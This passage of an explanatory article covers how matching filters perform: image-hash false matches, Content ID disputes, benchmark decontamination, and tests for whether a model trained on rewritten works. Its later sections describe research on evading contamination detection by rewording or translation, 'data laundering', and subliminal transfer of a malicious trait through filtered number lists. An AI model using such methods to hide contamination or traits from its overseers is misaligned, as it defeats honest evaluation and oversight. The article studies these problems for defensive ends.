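In a letter to Senator Charles Grassley on 22 April, Amazon (2026) said it had retracted the 1,093,671 false reports and given NCMEC the web addresses of the confirmed items where it had them. It said it had also introduced "additional filtering mechanisms" that substantially reduce false matches, but it gave no new error rate. NCMEC says that Amazon's reports improved significantly in the first months of 2026.

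### How quickly false matches grow

The false-match rate depends on the length of the reference set as well as on the threshold, because a filter compares each item with every entry. If q is the chance that two unrelated pictures match, the chance that an unrelated picture matches at least one of M entries is about

f = 1 − (1 − q)^M

which is close to M · q as long as that product is small. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, the test of copy detectors on product photographs, allowed one unrelated pair in ten million to match. That seems strict, but with a million reference images it means that nearly 10% of unrelated pictures would match something. The detection rates in that test, up to 75.5%, are therefore higher than a large platform could expect at a threshold it could afford.

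Measurements on real pictures also show false matches rising with the size of the reference set. *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks*, by a group at Imperial College London, found that PDQ at the strictest threshold tested wrongly flagged about 0.02% of unrelated images with 100,000 entries in the reference set and 0.11% with 500,000. NCMEC shares a list of 12.1 million hashes, far larger than either test set. Adding altered copies to the list, the other common response to disguise, also enlarges the reference set, but the 800 versions of the Christchurch video would add almost nothing to a list of that size.

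Widening the threshold has a much steeper effect. The Imperial group estimated how many images a filter would wrongly flag each day if it checked the 4.5 billion that WhatsApp users shared daily in 2017. Its 2021 figures cover PDQ and pHash, an older public hash, and assume 100,000 reference images. In a 2022 post, Imperial College London researchers added a hash built from a winning network in Facebook's Image Similarity Challenge and assumed a million reference images.

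| Hash | Narrowest threshold | Middle threshold | Widest threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDQ | 1 million | 130 million | 1.6 billion |
| pHash | 2 million | 104 million | 3.3 billion |
| Learned hash | 45 million | 450 million | 900 million |

PDQ's middle threshold allows 15 more of the 256 bits to differ than its narrowest threshold does, which multiplies the false matches by 130. Allowing five more bits to differ multiplies them by another factor of 12.

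The last row adds little information, because the researchers chose thresholds that would wrongly flag 1%, 10% and 20% of images, and the daily totals are just those shares of 4.5 billion. They describe the 1% threshold as typical of practice, which is hard to believe, since no messaging company could deal with 45 million false flags a day. The 2021 group was more careful and wrote that its two wider PDQ thresholds would probably produce too many false matches to be usable. It included them to find out whether a very tolerant filter would at least stop evasion.

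Even at PDQ's widest threshold, where more than a third of innocent pictures match, the attack succeeded on 73% of images with changes that the researchers considered imperceptible. With 500,000 reference images, that threshold caught about three quarters of the altered pictures, but many of them matched the wrong entry, because a large share of all possible pictures falls within that threshold of something on the list.

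### False matches in PhotoDNA and NeuralHash

The estimates for public hashes may not apply to the two best-known proprietary hashes. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel tested those two on 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces, including at least 4,629 duplicates or near-duplicates. They compared every pair of pictures and checked by eye whether the matching pictures were alike. For PhotoDNA, they used two thresholds from a range that earlier research had recommended. They then estimated what share of pictures would have a false match in larger collections.

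| PhotoDNA | Stricter threshold | Looser threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicates missed | 24.1% | 17.8% |
| False pairs found | 1 | 32 |
| Estimated share with a false match, 1 million pictures | 0.005% | 0.16% |
| 10 million pictures | 0.05% | 1.6% |
| 100 million pictures | 0.51% | 16.1% |

To extrapolate, the researchers calculated the length of a random code that would produce as many accidental matches. PhotoDNA's 1,152-bit codes matched by accident about as often as random codes of 34 bits at the stricter threshold and 29 bits at the looser one. Because the researchers compared each picture with all the others, their estimate for ten million pictures also approximates how often a new portrait would match something on a list of ten million faces.

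In the test set, the looser threshold found 294 more duplicates and 31 more false pairs. That ratio depends on how common duplicates are, and one picture in 44 was a duplicate. If duplicates had been ten thousand times rarer, roughly as rare as the confirmed items in Amazon's scan under the two-billion assumption, the same change would have added about 1,000 false pairs for each additional duplicate.

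NeuralHash missed more duplicates. When the researchers counted only identical codes as matches, it produced 12 false pairs and missed 64.7% of the duplicates. Apple's documents indicate that its system would also have accepted close codes, which would have found more duplicates but produced more false matches.

The European Commission has put PhotoDNA's false-match rate at no more than one in 50 billion. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel trace this figure to a 2019 report by Farid, who developed PhotoDNA with Microsoft. The report did not explain how he arrived at it. How close PhotoDNA comes to that rate depends on whether errors are counted per pair of images compared or per image checked against the whole list. At the stricter threshold, the test set produced one false match in about 20 billion pairs, which is not far from the claim. At that rate, checking images against a list of ten million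 would produce a false match for about one image in 2,000. Microsoft, NCMEC and Farid originally set the figure in 2008 as a limit on misclassified images, and by that measure Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel are right that PhotoDNA misses it by many orders of magnitude.

Their estimates for real platforms are still uncertain. One false pair at the stricter threshold is little to extrapolate from. Celebrity portraits also resemble each other far more than the images in a mixed collection do, and neither hash produced any false match on a separate set of pictures without people. The researchers asked organisations that hold abuse images for an independent test but had received no positive response when they submitted the paper.

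### Content ID and its disputes

YouTube's Content ID operates where copies are common. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025* reports that copyright holders made 2,502,941,368 claims that year, up 14% from 2024. Uploaders disputed 12,840,608 of them (0.51%) and won 67.42% of the disputes. Of the uploaders who lost and then appealed, 75% won.

Uploaders therefore overturned about 8.7 million claims at the first stage, or 0.35% of the total, but this does not mean that the other 99.65% were correct.

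Some of the overturned claims were not false matches. YouTube's *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools* explains that the uploader wins a dispute if the claimant does not answer within 30 days. An uploader with a licence or a right to quote may also win, even though the filter identified the work correctly. Other cases result from errors in the reference set. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024* repeats YouTube's example of a news channel that added NASA footage of a Mars rover to its reference files. The filter then matched everybody else who used this public-domain footage, including NASA.

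The larger distortion is that disputes undercount wrong claims, because most people who receive one have little reason to contest it. In more than 90% of cases the copyright holder leaves the video up and takes the advertising revenue, which for most small channels is next to nothing. Disputing also carries a risk, since the claimant can respond by requesting the video's removal. Uploaders appealed 9.9% of removals requested through YouTube's public web form, about 19 times the dispute rate for Content ID. Part of that gap reflects the many abusive requests made through the form, but uploaders also have more reason to contest the loss of a video than the loss of its revenue.

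If 1% of the undisputed claims were wrong, that would be 25 million errors, nearly three times as many as uploaders corrected. Nobody outside YouTube knows the true error rate. Uploaders' win rate in disputes has changed little. EFF, a digital rights group, reported a rate of 60% for the first half of 2021, when uploaders also disputed fewer than 1% of claims.

Amazon's scan had no dispute process, and one would hardly have been workable, because the owner of a holiday photograph on a public website doesn't learn that a developer's software has flagged it. The errors were found only when people looked at the flagged items. Owners of most material that AI developers collect from the web don't learn of flags either.

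### Second checks and human review

A loose threshold does much less harm if it only selects candidates for a second check, as in the retrieve-then-judge design. To bring Amazon's precision to 50%, a second check would have to reject 249 of every 250 false matches while keeping the real ones. That is far easier than building a single filter that errs once in 457,000 items. But it works only if the second check makes different mistakes from the first. Two hashes that both respond mainly to the layout of light and dark will often be wrong about the same pictures. Each check also misses some copies, so two checks that each have 90% recall catch 81% of copies together if their misses are unrelated.

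Apple calculated its planned minimum of 30 matches per account from NeuralHash's false-match rate. It had measured a rate of three in 100 million, according to Educated Guesswork's *More on Apple's Client-side CSAM Scanning*. To be safe, it assumed one in a million and a photo library larger than any customer's, and chose a minimum that kept the risk of wrongly flagging an account below one in a trillion. If false matches occur independently and an account should have λ of them on average, the chance of exactly j is

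P(j) = e^(−λ) · λ^j / j!

A library of a million photographs gives λ = 1, and the chance of 30 or more false matches is then less than one in 10³². Even with five million photographs, it stays far below one in a trillion. But false matches are not fully independent, since thirty similar portraits of one child might all match the same entry. The rule also misses anyone with fewer than 30 listed images, and a developer can't apply it to pictures from the web because they don't belong to accounts.

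Human review remains the most common second check. Amazon's photo storage service, which uses Thorn's software, has people verify the matches and reported 21,437 images in 2025. Ofcom's draft guidance on intimate images advises providers to review a larger share of matches when they have set a perceptual hash to favour recall, unless another technology verifies them. A smaller share may be enough when the provider has good reason to trust its matches and review would delay the removal of a harmful image. Ofcom also wants providers to consider how a wrong decision would harm the user, such as through loss of account access or advertising income, and how quickly they could reverse it.

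People can review flags by hand only if there are few enough of them. Assuming ten seconds per flag, Amazon's 1.1 million would take about 3,050 hours, or a year and a half of one person's working time. The company could have done that before it filed the reports. *Bugs in our Pockets* (2021), a critique of scanning on users' devices, argues that a filter loose enough to catch deliberately altered images would flag so many more pictures that manual review would be infeasible. PDQ's middle threshold is an example, since checking 130 million false flags a day at the same pace would take about 45,000 people working eight hours each.

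## Matching filters that developers run on training data

Developers of language models match text much as Turnitin does, but on a much larger scale. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports that four of the six K2-Horizon models, which an institute in Abu Dhabi released in 2026, were trained on 22 trillion tokens. Before training a model, developers use software to compare the documents in its training data with each other and with lists of test questions. Many copies get through because people and programs have reworded or translated them, usually for reasons other than evading a filter.

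### Deduplication

Deduplication removes documents that largely repeat others in the same collection, such as mirrored websites and reposted news articles. It saves computation and makes a model less likely to memorize a passage. Exact hashing finds identical documents. For near-copies, developers commonly use MinHash, which estimates the Jaccard similarity of two documents without comparing their full text.

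As in winnowing, the software turns each run of words into a number, but it keeps only the smallest number in the whole document. The chance that two documents have the same smallest number equals their Jaccard similarity J, because every run in either document is equally likely to produce the smallest number, and the numbers match only if that run occurs in both. Repeating this with 128 hash functions gives each document a signature of 128 numbers. The share of positions at which two signatures match estimates J.

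Comparing the signatures of a billion documents pair by pair would still take about 500 million billion comparisons. The software therefore cuts each signature into b bands of r numbers and compares only documents that agree on at least one whole band. The chance of that is

1 − (1 − J^r)^b

With 16 bands of eight numbers each, the software compares 95% of the pairs with a similarity of 0.8, but only 6% of those at 0.5.

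Light rewording is usually enough for a copy to escape detection. If somebody replaces one word in ten at random, 59% of the five-word runs survive. The changed runs also enlarge the union of the two documents' runs, so their Jaccard similarity J falls to about 0.42, and the chance that the software compares the documents at all is 1.5%.

### Decontamination by n-gram overlap

Decontamination targets benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. Developers also use benchmark scores to choose between versions of a model during training, so contamination can lead them to choose a worse one, as NVIDIA points out in its report on two open models, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026).

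For GPT-3 in 2020, OpenAI counted it as contamination if a document shared any run of 13 words with a test. For GPT-4 in 2023, it used any shared string of 50 characters. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) reviews the rules that developers disclosed for nine models. The run lengths ranged from 10 to 20, and every method that the developers named compares wording. Only Google's report on Gemini 2.5 mentions matching by meaning, and it gives no details.

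A rule that needs only one shared run of words tolerates scattered edits better than MinHash does. If somebody replaces one word in ten of a 50-word question at random, a run of 13 words survives in 87% of cases, compared with 23% if they replace one word in four.

The K2-Horizon developers adapted an open tool from the Allen Institute for AI, a US research organisation. The tool splits each test item into a question, an answer and, if there is one, a passage, so a document that copies only the question scores lower than one that copies everything. It indexes hashes of the item's eight-token runs, looks for the same runs in every training document, and extends each match token by token. It scores the overlap, giving rare runs more weight than common ones and requiring closer agreement for short items. The developers removed every document that scored 0.85 or higher.

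The weights prevent stock phrases from causing matches. Suppose eight of a question's 20 runs belong to a stock phrase and have a weight of 1 each, while the other 12 are rare and have a weight of 6 each. A document that shares only the stock phrase contains 40% of the runs but scores 8/80, or 0.1.

To save time, the tool does not look up every run in a training document, only every m-th one. A copied passage of ℓ tokens contains ℓ − n + 1 runs of n tokens, so the tool is certain to look up at least one of them if

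m ≤ ℓ − n + 1

With runs of eight tokens and the tool's default of m = 10, the passage must have at least 17 tokens to match. *Jais 3* (2026), the report on a model specialising in Arabic, found that 7.61% of the test entries were too short to match at that setting, while none were too short at m = 3. The Jais developers also reduced variant Arabic spellings to a single form before matching, because the same sentence can be written with different letters and vowel marks.

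The K2-Horizon developers scanned their data for 208 benchmarks and removed matches for the 18 on which they report results. In the main count, they removed 88,625 documents containing 197,149 matches. In the worst-affected dataset, only 0.026% of documents matched. About 87% of the matches scored 0.95 or higher, so they were nearly exact copies. The developers state that a paraphrased or translated test item "will not be found", so these low rates do not show how many reworded items remain.

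### False matches and missed exact copies

N-gram filters also remove harmless text. In *MiST* (2026), a 13-gram filter removed about 3.78% of the candidate training samples for cybersecurity models. Most were synthetic texts that cited the same catalogue numbers for software flaws and attack techniques as the test questions. A filter removed 60,367 of 346,751 examples (17.41%) from one multilingual dataset for a European family of open models, and *Apertus 1.5* (2026) attributes most of these removals to false matches. The same procedure removed 47 of the 219,223 examples in another multilingual dataset.

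A false match does a developer little harm when data are plentiful, as in Amazon's image scan, but it does more in a language or subject with few good texts. The developers of a model that writes formal mathematical proofs therefore let software confirm only exact matches of a minimum length and had people review approximate ones (*daVinci-Prover* (2026)).

Some developers' training data still contain plain copies of test problems. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four open base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. The researchers gave each model some solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out 96.3% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, along with their official solutions, including a typing error in one of them. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base did so for 9.1%.

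The researchers counted an item only if the whole question and answer matched, so an ordinary n-gram filter with HumanEval in its reference set should have caught these copies. When they marked every reproduced item wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.17 to 68.55, and it dropped from first to last among the four models.

### A reworded test set

Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) gave the first clear demonstration that rewording defeats decontamination, in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*. In one example, a problem from GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic problems, begins "Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs per day", and the reworded version begins "Janet's ducks produce 16 eggs each day". Both go on to ask what Janet earns from the eggs she doesn't eat or bake with. The numbers and the calculation are the same, but the two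 texts share no run of more than four words, so a filter that looks for shared runs of ten words finds no match.

The researchers trained small open models on reworded test questions and then tested them on the original questions. They tested Llama 2 13B, a Meta model with 13 billion parameters, on GSM8K and on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. They tested CodeLlama 13B, its counterpart for programming, on HumanEval.

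| Test | Score before (%) | Score after training on reworded questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 54.8 | 85.9 |
| GSM8K | 28.7 | 95.3 |
| HumanEval | 36.0 | 81.1 |

GPT-4, the most capable model of the time, scored 67.0 on HumanEval. Training on translated test data also gave much of the benefit. After training on MMLU questions and answer options in Chinese, Llama 2 13B scored 80.9 on the English test. Training on HumanEval solutions written in C helped less, raising CodeLlama's Python score from 36.0 to 48.2.

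These gains are close to the largest that disguised copies could produce, because the models in the MMLU experiment trained on the reworded questions 16 times, while in real training data a few reworded questions lie among billions of other documents. But the experiment showed that a model can learn a test's answers from text that a standard filter does not flag.

It also exposed false matches. An n-gram filter matched two different questions about group theory because they had the same four answer options ("True, True", "False, False" and so on). Embeddings placed a reworded question on American history close to the original, but also close to other questions on the subject.

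### Accidental disguise

Yang and colleagues also searched real training data, using an embedding search and then a language model to judge the matches. In parts of two widely used collections, RedPajama and StarCoder, they found overlaps with 8% to 18% of HumanEval. A set of programming exercises generated by GPT-3.5 contained reworded versions of 12.8% of HumanEval's problems. Nobody had reworded them to disguise them, and GPT-3.5 had probably been trained on the problems, or similar ones, and produced variations.

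Developers now generate much more text in this way. K2-Horizon's training data include about 10 trillion synthetic tokens. NVIDIA translated English web pages, mathematics and question-and-answer texts into 22 Indian languages. This yielded about 2.83 trillion tokens, but NVIDIA trained its own model on only a small part of them. If a source page quotes a test question, its translation contains the same question, but no English n-gram can match it. For the same reason, translation defeated nearly all the plagiarism checkers in the 2020 comparison.

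Spiesberger and colleagues measured how common semantic duplicates of test questions are in the training data for Olmo 3, which its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes in full. They counted a training text as a semantic duplicate if learning to solve the problem in it would be enough to solve the test question. They searched 1% of the main training data and all the data from the later stages, about 260 gigabytes altogether. An embedding network retrieved the closest texts for each question, a language model classified each pair, and a stronger model rechecked the pairs the first had marked as duplicates.

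Every problem in MBPP, a test of basic Python programming, had at least one semantic duplicate. So did 75.9% of a set of problems from the contest site CodeForces. Spiesberger and colleagues then ran reconstructions of published filters on the pairs they had found. This table gives the percentage of duplicates that each filter would have removed:

| Filter | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's rule (50 characters) | 6.52 | 0.27 |
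| GPT-3's rule (runs of 13) | 6.09 | 0.10 |
| Olmo 3's procedure | 5.83 | 0.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5's procedure | 0.78 | 0.04 |
| MinHash plus runs of 13 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| All methods combined | 10.87 | 0.57 |

The Olmo developers had already filtered their data, so some of the remaining duplicates were ones that such filters miss. The figures would probably be higher for unfiltered text.

Some of these pairs are also duplicates only in a loose sense. In 63.2% of the CodeForces pairs and 42.9% of the MBPP pairs that the researchers classified, the two problems are different but can be solved with the same algorithm. One MBPP task is to pick the even numbers out of a list, an exercise any teacher might assign without having seen the test.

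Other pairs are the same problem in another language. Between 1.0% and 1.6% were in a different human language, and 7.9% of the MBPP pairs used a different programming language. For an MBPP task to sort a dictionary by value, the search found code with the same instruction in Chinese.

To find out whether such duplicates affect scores, the researchers trained three models on 9,500 ordinary examples and 500 new versions of murder mysteries from a reasoning test called MuSR. There were four new versions of each of 125 mysteries, half of the test's total. On the other half, which did not appear in the training data in any form, the models' accuracy was 10 to 11 percentage points higher than after training on 10,000 ordinary examples. The models had evidently learned how this kind of puzzle works. Training on texts that were close to the mysteries in an embedding but were not duplicates changed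 the score very little.

The researchers describe the dose of four duplicates per question as realistic. That is harder to accept, because they estimated it from MBPP, where the exercises are commonplace, and found no natural duplicates of MuSR in Olmo's data. The results are good evidence of what this dose can do, but they don't establish that existing models' MuSR scores are inflated as much as in the experiment.

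### NVIDIA's search and judge

NVIDIA checked Nemotron 3.5's post-training data, the examples that turn a base model into an assistant, against 30 benchmarks. Because wording is too strict a test and embeddings are too loose, it used both only to select possible matches and let a language model make the decision. Yang and colleagues had proposed this retrieve-then-judge design for decontamination in 2023.

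The software first reduces each training sample to its problem statement and strips out recurring templates. Then it compares the statement with every benchmark question. It counts how many of the question's n-grams appear in the sample, which finds verbatim copies even inside a long text, and it compares embeddings of parts of the two texts, which finds paraphrases. It sends the closest pairs to the judge.

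The judge assigns each pair to a category. Direct copies, paraphrases, leaked answers and leaked methods count as contamination, but similar style alone does not. The judge also rates how severe the contamination is, and the software removes only the samples rated severe.

The published percentages imply about 23 million training samples and 30,000 benchmark questions, or some 700 billion pairs, too many for a judge to read. The judge found severe contamination in only about 3% of the pairs that the search selected. If NVIDIA had removed everything the search selected, most of what it discarded would have been harmless or only slightly contaminated.

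To test the system, NVIDIA generated more than 10,000 altered versions of questions from two benchmarks, Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions). The 13 kinds of alteration ranged from typing errors and cropping to paraphrase, translation and abstract restatement. NVIDIA mixed the altered questions with a similar number of unrelated samples from the same fields. The judge identified 87.5% of the altered Terminal-Bench questions and 79.1% of the altered GPQA questions, and wrongly flagged one unrelated sample.

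The system removed 20,671 samples from the real data, about 0.09% of the total. They matched 1,808 benchmark questions, or 6.0%, from 22 of the 30 benchmarks. If the system's recall on real contamination was the same as on the test cases, it missed between 3,000 and 5,500 contaminated samples.

One false flag among some 10,000 unrelated samples is an excellent rate. At that rate, though, a filter would wrongly remove about 2,300 of 23 million samples, and because contamination is rare, those would make up one in nine of all the samples removed. The true number is probably lower, because the unrelated test samples came from the same fields as the questions, which made them harder to tell apart from contaminated ones than most training data would be. A single error is also too little for a precise estimate.

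The judge evaluates only the pairs that the search returns, so the system cannot catch anything the search misses. NVIDIA acknowledges that n-gram overlap misses any rephrasing and that similar style can distort the embedding comparison. Finding a translated or heavily abstracted question therefore depends on the embedding alone. NVIDIA also generated its test cases with software, and these may differ from accidental rewording on the web. The check did not cover the main training data, which contains most of the text.

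### Eight removal policies compared

NVIDIA did not measure how a simpler rule would have performed on the same data. In October 2026 an independent researcher published such a comparison for mathematics problems, *What Should We Remove?* (Xin, 2026). Xin checked 1,673,514 problems against 1,949 questions from six benchmarks. The problems came from 16 open collections that developers use for reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for correct answers.

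Xin tested eight rules for deciding which problems to remove. Two reviewers labelled 594 pairs of training problems and benchmark questions without knowing any rule's results. They agreed on 89.4% of the pairs, and a third review settled the rest. Xin set aside 146 pairs, from three collections and a separate group of benchmark questions, to check whether the results held on new data. The table gives the precision and recall of six of the rules on those 146 pairs.

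| Rule | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | Problems removed in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 100 | 7 | 82 |
| Exact match or similar wording | 70 | 30 | 1,021 |
| Same, or cosine similarity of at least 0.95 | 82 | 63 | 1,491 |
| Same, or cosine similarity of at least 0.90 | 67 | 88 | 2,720 |
| Same, or cosine similarity of at least 0.80 | 16 | 99 | 16,067 |
| Case-by-case judgement | 98 | 98 | 1,314 |

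Under the last rule, a language model judged most doubtful pairs individually, and fixed thresholds decided the pairs it had not read. No cosine threshold reached 90% on both measures. Lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.80 found nearly all the contamination but removed more than ten times as many problems, most of them legitimate. In a separate sample, reviewers checked every possible match for 80 training problems. The 0.80 rule removed 59 of them, 52 by mistake.

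Matching by embedding is hard in mathematics because many problems follow the same templates. Two questions about trains that meet between two towns can have almost the same embedding but different answers. Collections of math training problems also borrow heavily from each other. Xin cites work that traced 1.45 million such problems to 20 original sources.

Case-by-case judgement did less well on the other 448 pairs. Before seeing any labels, Xin had set a target of 90% precision, counting every unclear pair as an error. The judge's rule reached 81%, and the best cosine threshold reached only 21%. The rule removed only six problems, and reviewers confirmed no mistakes among them but could not decide on one. The evidence on recall is less complete, because Xin could count only contamination that the first search had proposed. All the problems were in English.

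The studies also disagree about what a filter should remove. Xin's reviewers treated a problem with the same scenario as a test question but different numbers as legitimate training data, so removing it counted as an error. Under Spiesberger and colleagues' definition, the same problem could be a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test question. NVIDIA's category of leaked methods is closer to this definition.

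A developer who only wants to stop a model from reciting answers can follow Xin and keep such problems. The MuSR experiment suggests that scores would still be somewhat inflated, because the models improved even on mysteries they had seen no version of. But removing every problem that uses the same method would take out much of what a student needs to learn mathematics.

### Dangerous subjects and hidden traits

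Filtering a dangerous subject out of training data takes a classifier, because there are no original documents to match against. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after filtering out text related to biological threats. They again started with a quick search, using a list of keywords to select suspicious documents, which a trained classifier then examined more carefully.

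The filtered models knew much less about biological threats and showed no loss of unrelated abilities. Their knowledge of the subject stayed low through up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about it, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training had withstood. But the filter controls only what a model learns during training, and the filtered models could still use the missing information when the researchers supplied it in a prompt.

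Some training data can influence a model without containing anything a filter could recognise. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) made a language model favour owls and had it write lists of numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything other than numbers, then trained a copy of the original model on the remaining lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy named the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before training.

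Harmful traits spread in the same way. The researchers collected lists of numbers from a model that earlier training had made malicious, then removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A second model trained on the rest gave harmful answers to harmless questions nearly 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for models trained on numbers from ordinary models. The researchers also asked language models to find the trait in the data, but the models did not do so reliably.

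Cloud and colleagues also proved that when two models start from the same parameters, a small enough training step on the first model's output, whatever its subject, moves the second model towards the first. In their experiments, the effect mostly disappeared when the models had different origins. A developer can therefore reduce the risk by recording which model generated each training text and not training a model on the output of a related model with a known fault.

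## Detecting from outside whether a model was trained on rewritten works

Developers can check their training data for test questions because they hold both, but authors and publishers who suspect that a company trained a model on their work usually have access only to the finished model. The developer may also have disguised the copies. *Combating Data Laundering in LLM Training* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2026) studies data laundering, in which a developer trains a model on rewritten versions of works so that tests using the originals find no trace. The study simulated the practice and did not document a company doing it on purpose. But developers already rewrite and translate text in bulk for ordinary reasons, which can hide a source just as well.

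### Tests for training use

A language model predicts each token from the tokens before it, and training raises the probabilities it assigns to the texts in its training data. Tests for training use, which researchers call membership inference attacks, look for this rise. The simplest one measures the loss, the model's average surprise per token. For a text x of T tokens,

L(x) = −(1/T) · Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), summed over t = 1, …, T

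where p is the probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next. If the four tokens of a phrase get probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7, the loss is 0.20. If they get 0.4, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1, it is 1.38.

A low loss alone is weak evidence that a model was trained on a text, because some texts are easy to predict. A standard legal disclaimer gets a low loss even from a model that was never trained on that document. Other tests correct for this by comparing the loss with another model's loss on the same text, by dividing it by the size of the compressed text, or by using only the words to which the model assigned the lowest probability. To establish an ordinary score, the tester also needs reference texts, which are comparable works that the model was certainly not trained on.

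The usual summary of a test's accuracy is the AUC, the area under a curve that plots the share of seen texts flagged against the share of unseen texts flagged at every possible threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen seen text looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen unseen one. Suppose three seen texts have losses of 1.1, 1.4 and 2.0, and three unseen texts have losses of 1.6, 2.2 and 2.5. The seen text has the lower loss in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUC is 8/9, or 0.89. A perfect test scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5.

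### What rewriting does to the tests

Li and colleagues trained a Llama 2 model on Wikipedia articles. Five tests separated the articles seen in training from unseen ones almost perfectly, with AUCs of 0.97 to 1.00. The researchers then had GPT-4o rewrite the articles in a lyrical style and trained the model on the rewritten versions instead. When they ran the same tests with the original articles, the AUCs fell to between 0.52 and 0.60, close to chance. At a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of unseen texts, the tests caught at least 85% of the seen articles before the rewriting and at most 10% after it.

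The starting scores were near-perfect largely because the model trained on about 100 texts 30 times each. In ordinary pre-training, a model typically trains on each document only once. *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (Ertan, Böge and colleagues, 2026) describes the tests as largely ineffective on documents used this way, so most rights holders would start with a much weaker signal than the one that rewriting removed in Li and colleagues' experiment.

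Ertan and colleagues trained a newer Llama model with three passes over texts from five collections, adjusting only a small set of added parameters. The average AUC across eight tests was 0.66 to 0.69, depending on the collection. The average was 0.56 to 0.60 when they trained on paraphrases, and 0.52 to 0.55 when the rewriting also removed names, numbers and dates. When they adjusted all of the model's parameters, the tests still reached about 0.7 to 0.8 after paraphrasing, so rewriting did not remove every trace of the original texts.

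They also argue that the model kept the knowledge in the paraphrased texts, but their evidence is thin. Language models graded answers to 325 questions, and the average score was about 47 without the extra training, 50 after training on the originals and 53 after training on paraphrases. Training on the originals added only about three points, so there was little knowledge for paraphrasing to lose.

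The evidence is clearer for benchmarks. Dekoninck, Müller and colleagues (2024) reported in *Evading Data Contamination Detection for Language Models Is (Too) Easy* that training on reworded benchmark questions raised scores by up to 15%, while the detection methods of the time did no better than guessing.

### Rewriting the test queries

If a model was trained on rewritten works, a rights holder may be more likely to detect this by testing it with rewritten works. The rights holder doesn't know how the developer rewrote the originals, so Li and colleagues search for a similar style. They use a second language model to rewrite the works and the reference texts in a range of styles, such as news report, interview or recipe. They keep the style that best separates the works from the reference texts, then refine it using text that the suspect model generates.

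The style it finds need not be the true one. For a model that had trained on Wikipedia articles rewritten as legal terms, the search settled on a list of frequently asked questions, which raised the average AUC from 0.73 to 0.83. The table shows the average results for four tests on models that had trained on Wikipedia articles rewritten in 23 styles:

| Test | AUC, original queries | AUC, rewritten queries | Seen texts caught, original queries | Seen texts caught, rewritten queries |
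|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.64 | 0.77 | 11% | 26% |
| Comparison with another model | 0.69 | 0.75 | 15% | 30% |
| Compressed size | 0.64 | 0.69 | 15% | 19% |
| Least likely words | 0.64 | 0.75 | 12% | 25% |

The last two columns use a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of unseen texts. At a 1% false-positive rate, which is closer to what an accusation requires, the tests detected only 6% to 11% of seen texts, even with rewritten queries.

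As with other filters, most flags are wrong when real copies are rare. If the developer used one work in 100, and the test catches 11% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest, only 10% of the flags are right. A publisher can learn more by testing its whole catalogue than by testing a single book. With 1,000 works, a test with a 1% false-positive rate would flag about ten if the developer used none of them, and 60 to 110 if it used them all. That gap is too large to be chance if the errors are independent and the reference texts are comparable.

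Because the method searches for whatever makes the works stand out, it could find a difference by luck. Li and colleagues checked this on a model that had not trained on the works in any form. After the search, the AUCs were between 0.44 and 0.50, so the method produced no false evidence of training in this check, which covered only one model and two collections.

The main weakness is that all the laundering was simulated, on 200 texts at a time, with 2023 models of about seven billion parameters. On web text and on posts from the forum Hacker News, the AUCs after the search were only 0.62 to 0.67. When people had done the rewriting, the search improved three tests and made a fourth worse. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that their list of styles is too coarse for some rewriting. For articles rewritten as academic papers, the search raised the average AUC only from 0.53 to 0.55.

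A different approach, described in *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (Yin, Morris and colleagues, 2026), trains a copy of the suspect model further. The copy receives the opening of each text and is rewarded for producing something close to the rest. Texts from the original training data should become easier to reproduce than others. On problems from a mathematics competition, the AUC was 0.86 for both the original wording and a paraphrase. On book excerpts, it was 0.78 for the originals and 0.75 for paraphrases. On a difficult set of Wikipedia articles, where most older tests did no better than chance, the AUC was only 0.61.

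The method needs the model's weights, so outsiders can use it only on models whose developers publish them. The older tests need the probabilities that the model assigns to a text, and not every commercial service provides those.

### Translated test questions

Translation removes even more of the original wording. Yang and colleagues showed in 2023 that training on Chinese versions of test questions raises a model's English score. Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026), in *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, examined whether outside tests would detect training on translated questions. They trained four small open models on English questions and added increasing amounts of the MMLU exam in Arabic.

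All four models scored higher on the English exam. Mistral gained the most, from 57.7% to 69.0%, and Qwen the least, from 55.3% to 58.1%. A test based on the least likely words, applied in English, had AUCs of 0.33 to 0.44, worse than guessing. A second test shuffled the answer options and checked whether the model still chose the position where the right answer had been. It gave a clear signal only for Llama.

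Abbas and colleagues then compared each model's answers to the same questions in English, Arabic and French. Independent guesses among four options would agree in all three languages about 6% of the time. After training on the Arabic questions, agreement rose in all four models, from 9% to a peak of 80% for Qwen and from 27% to 85% for Gemma.

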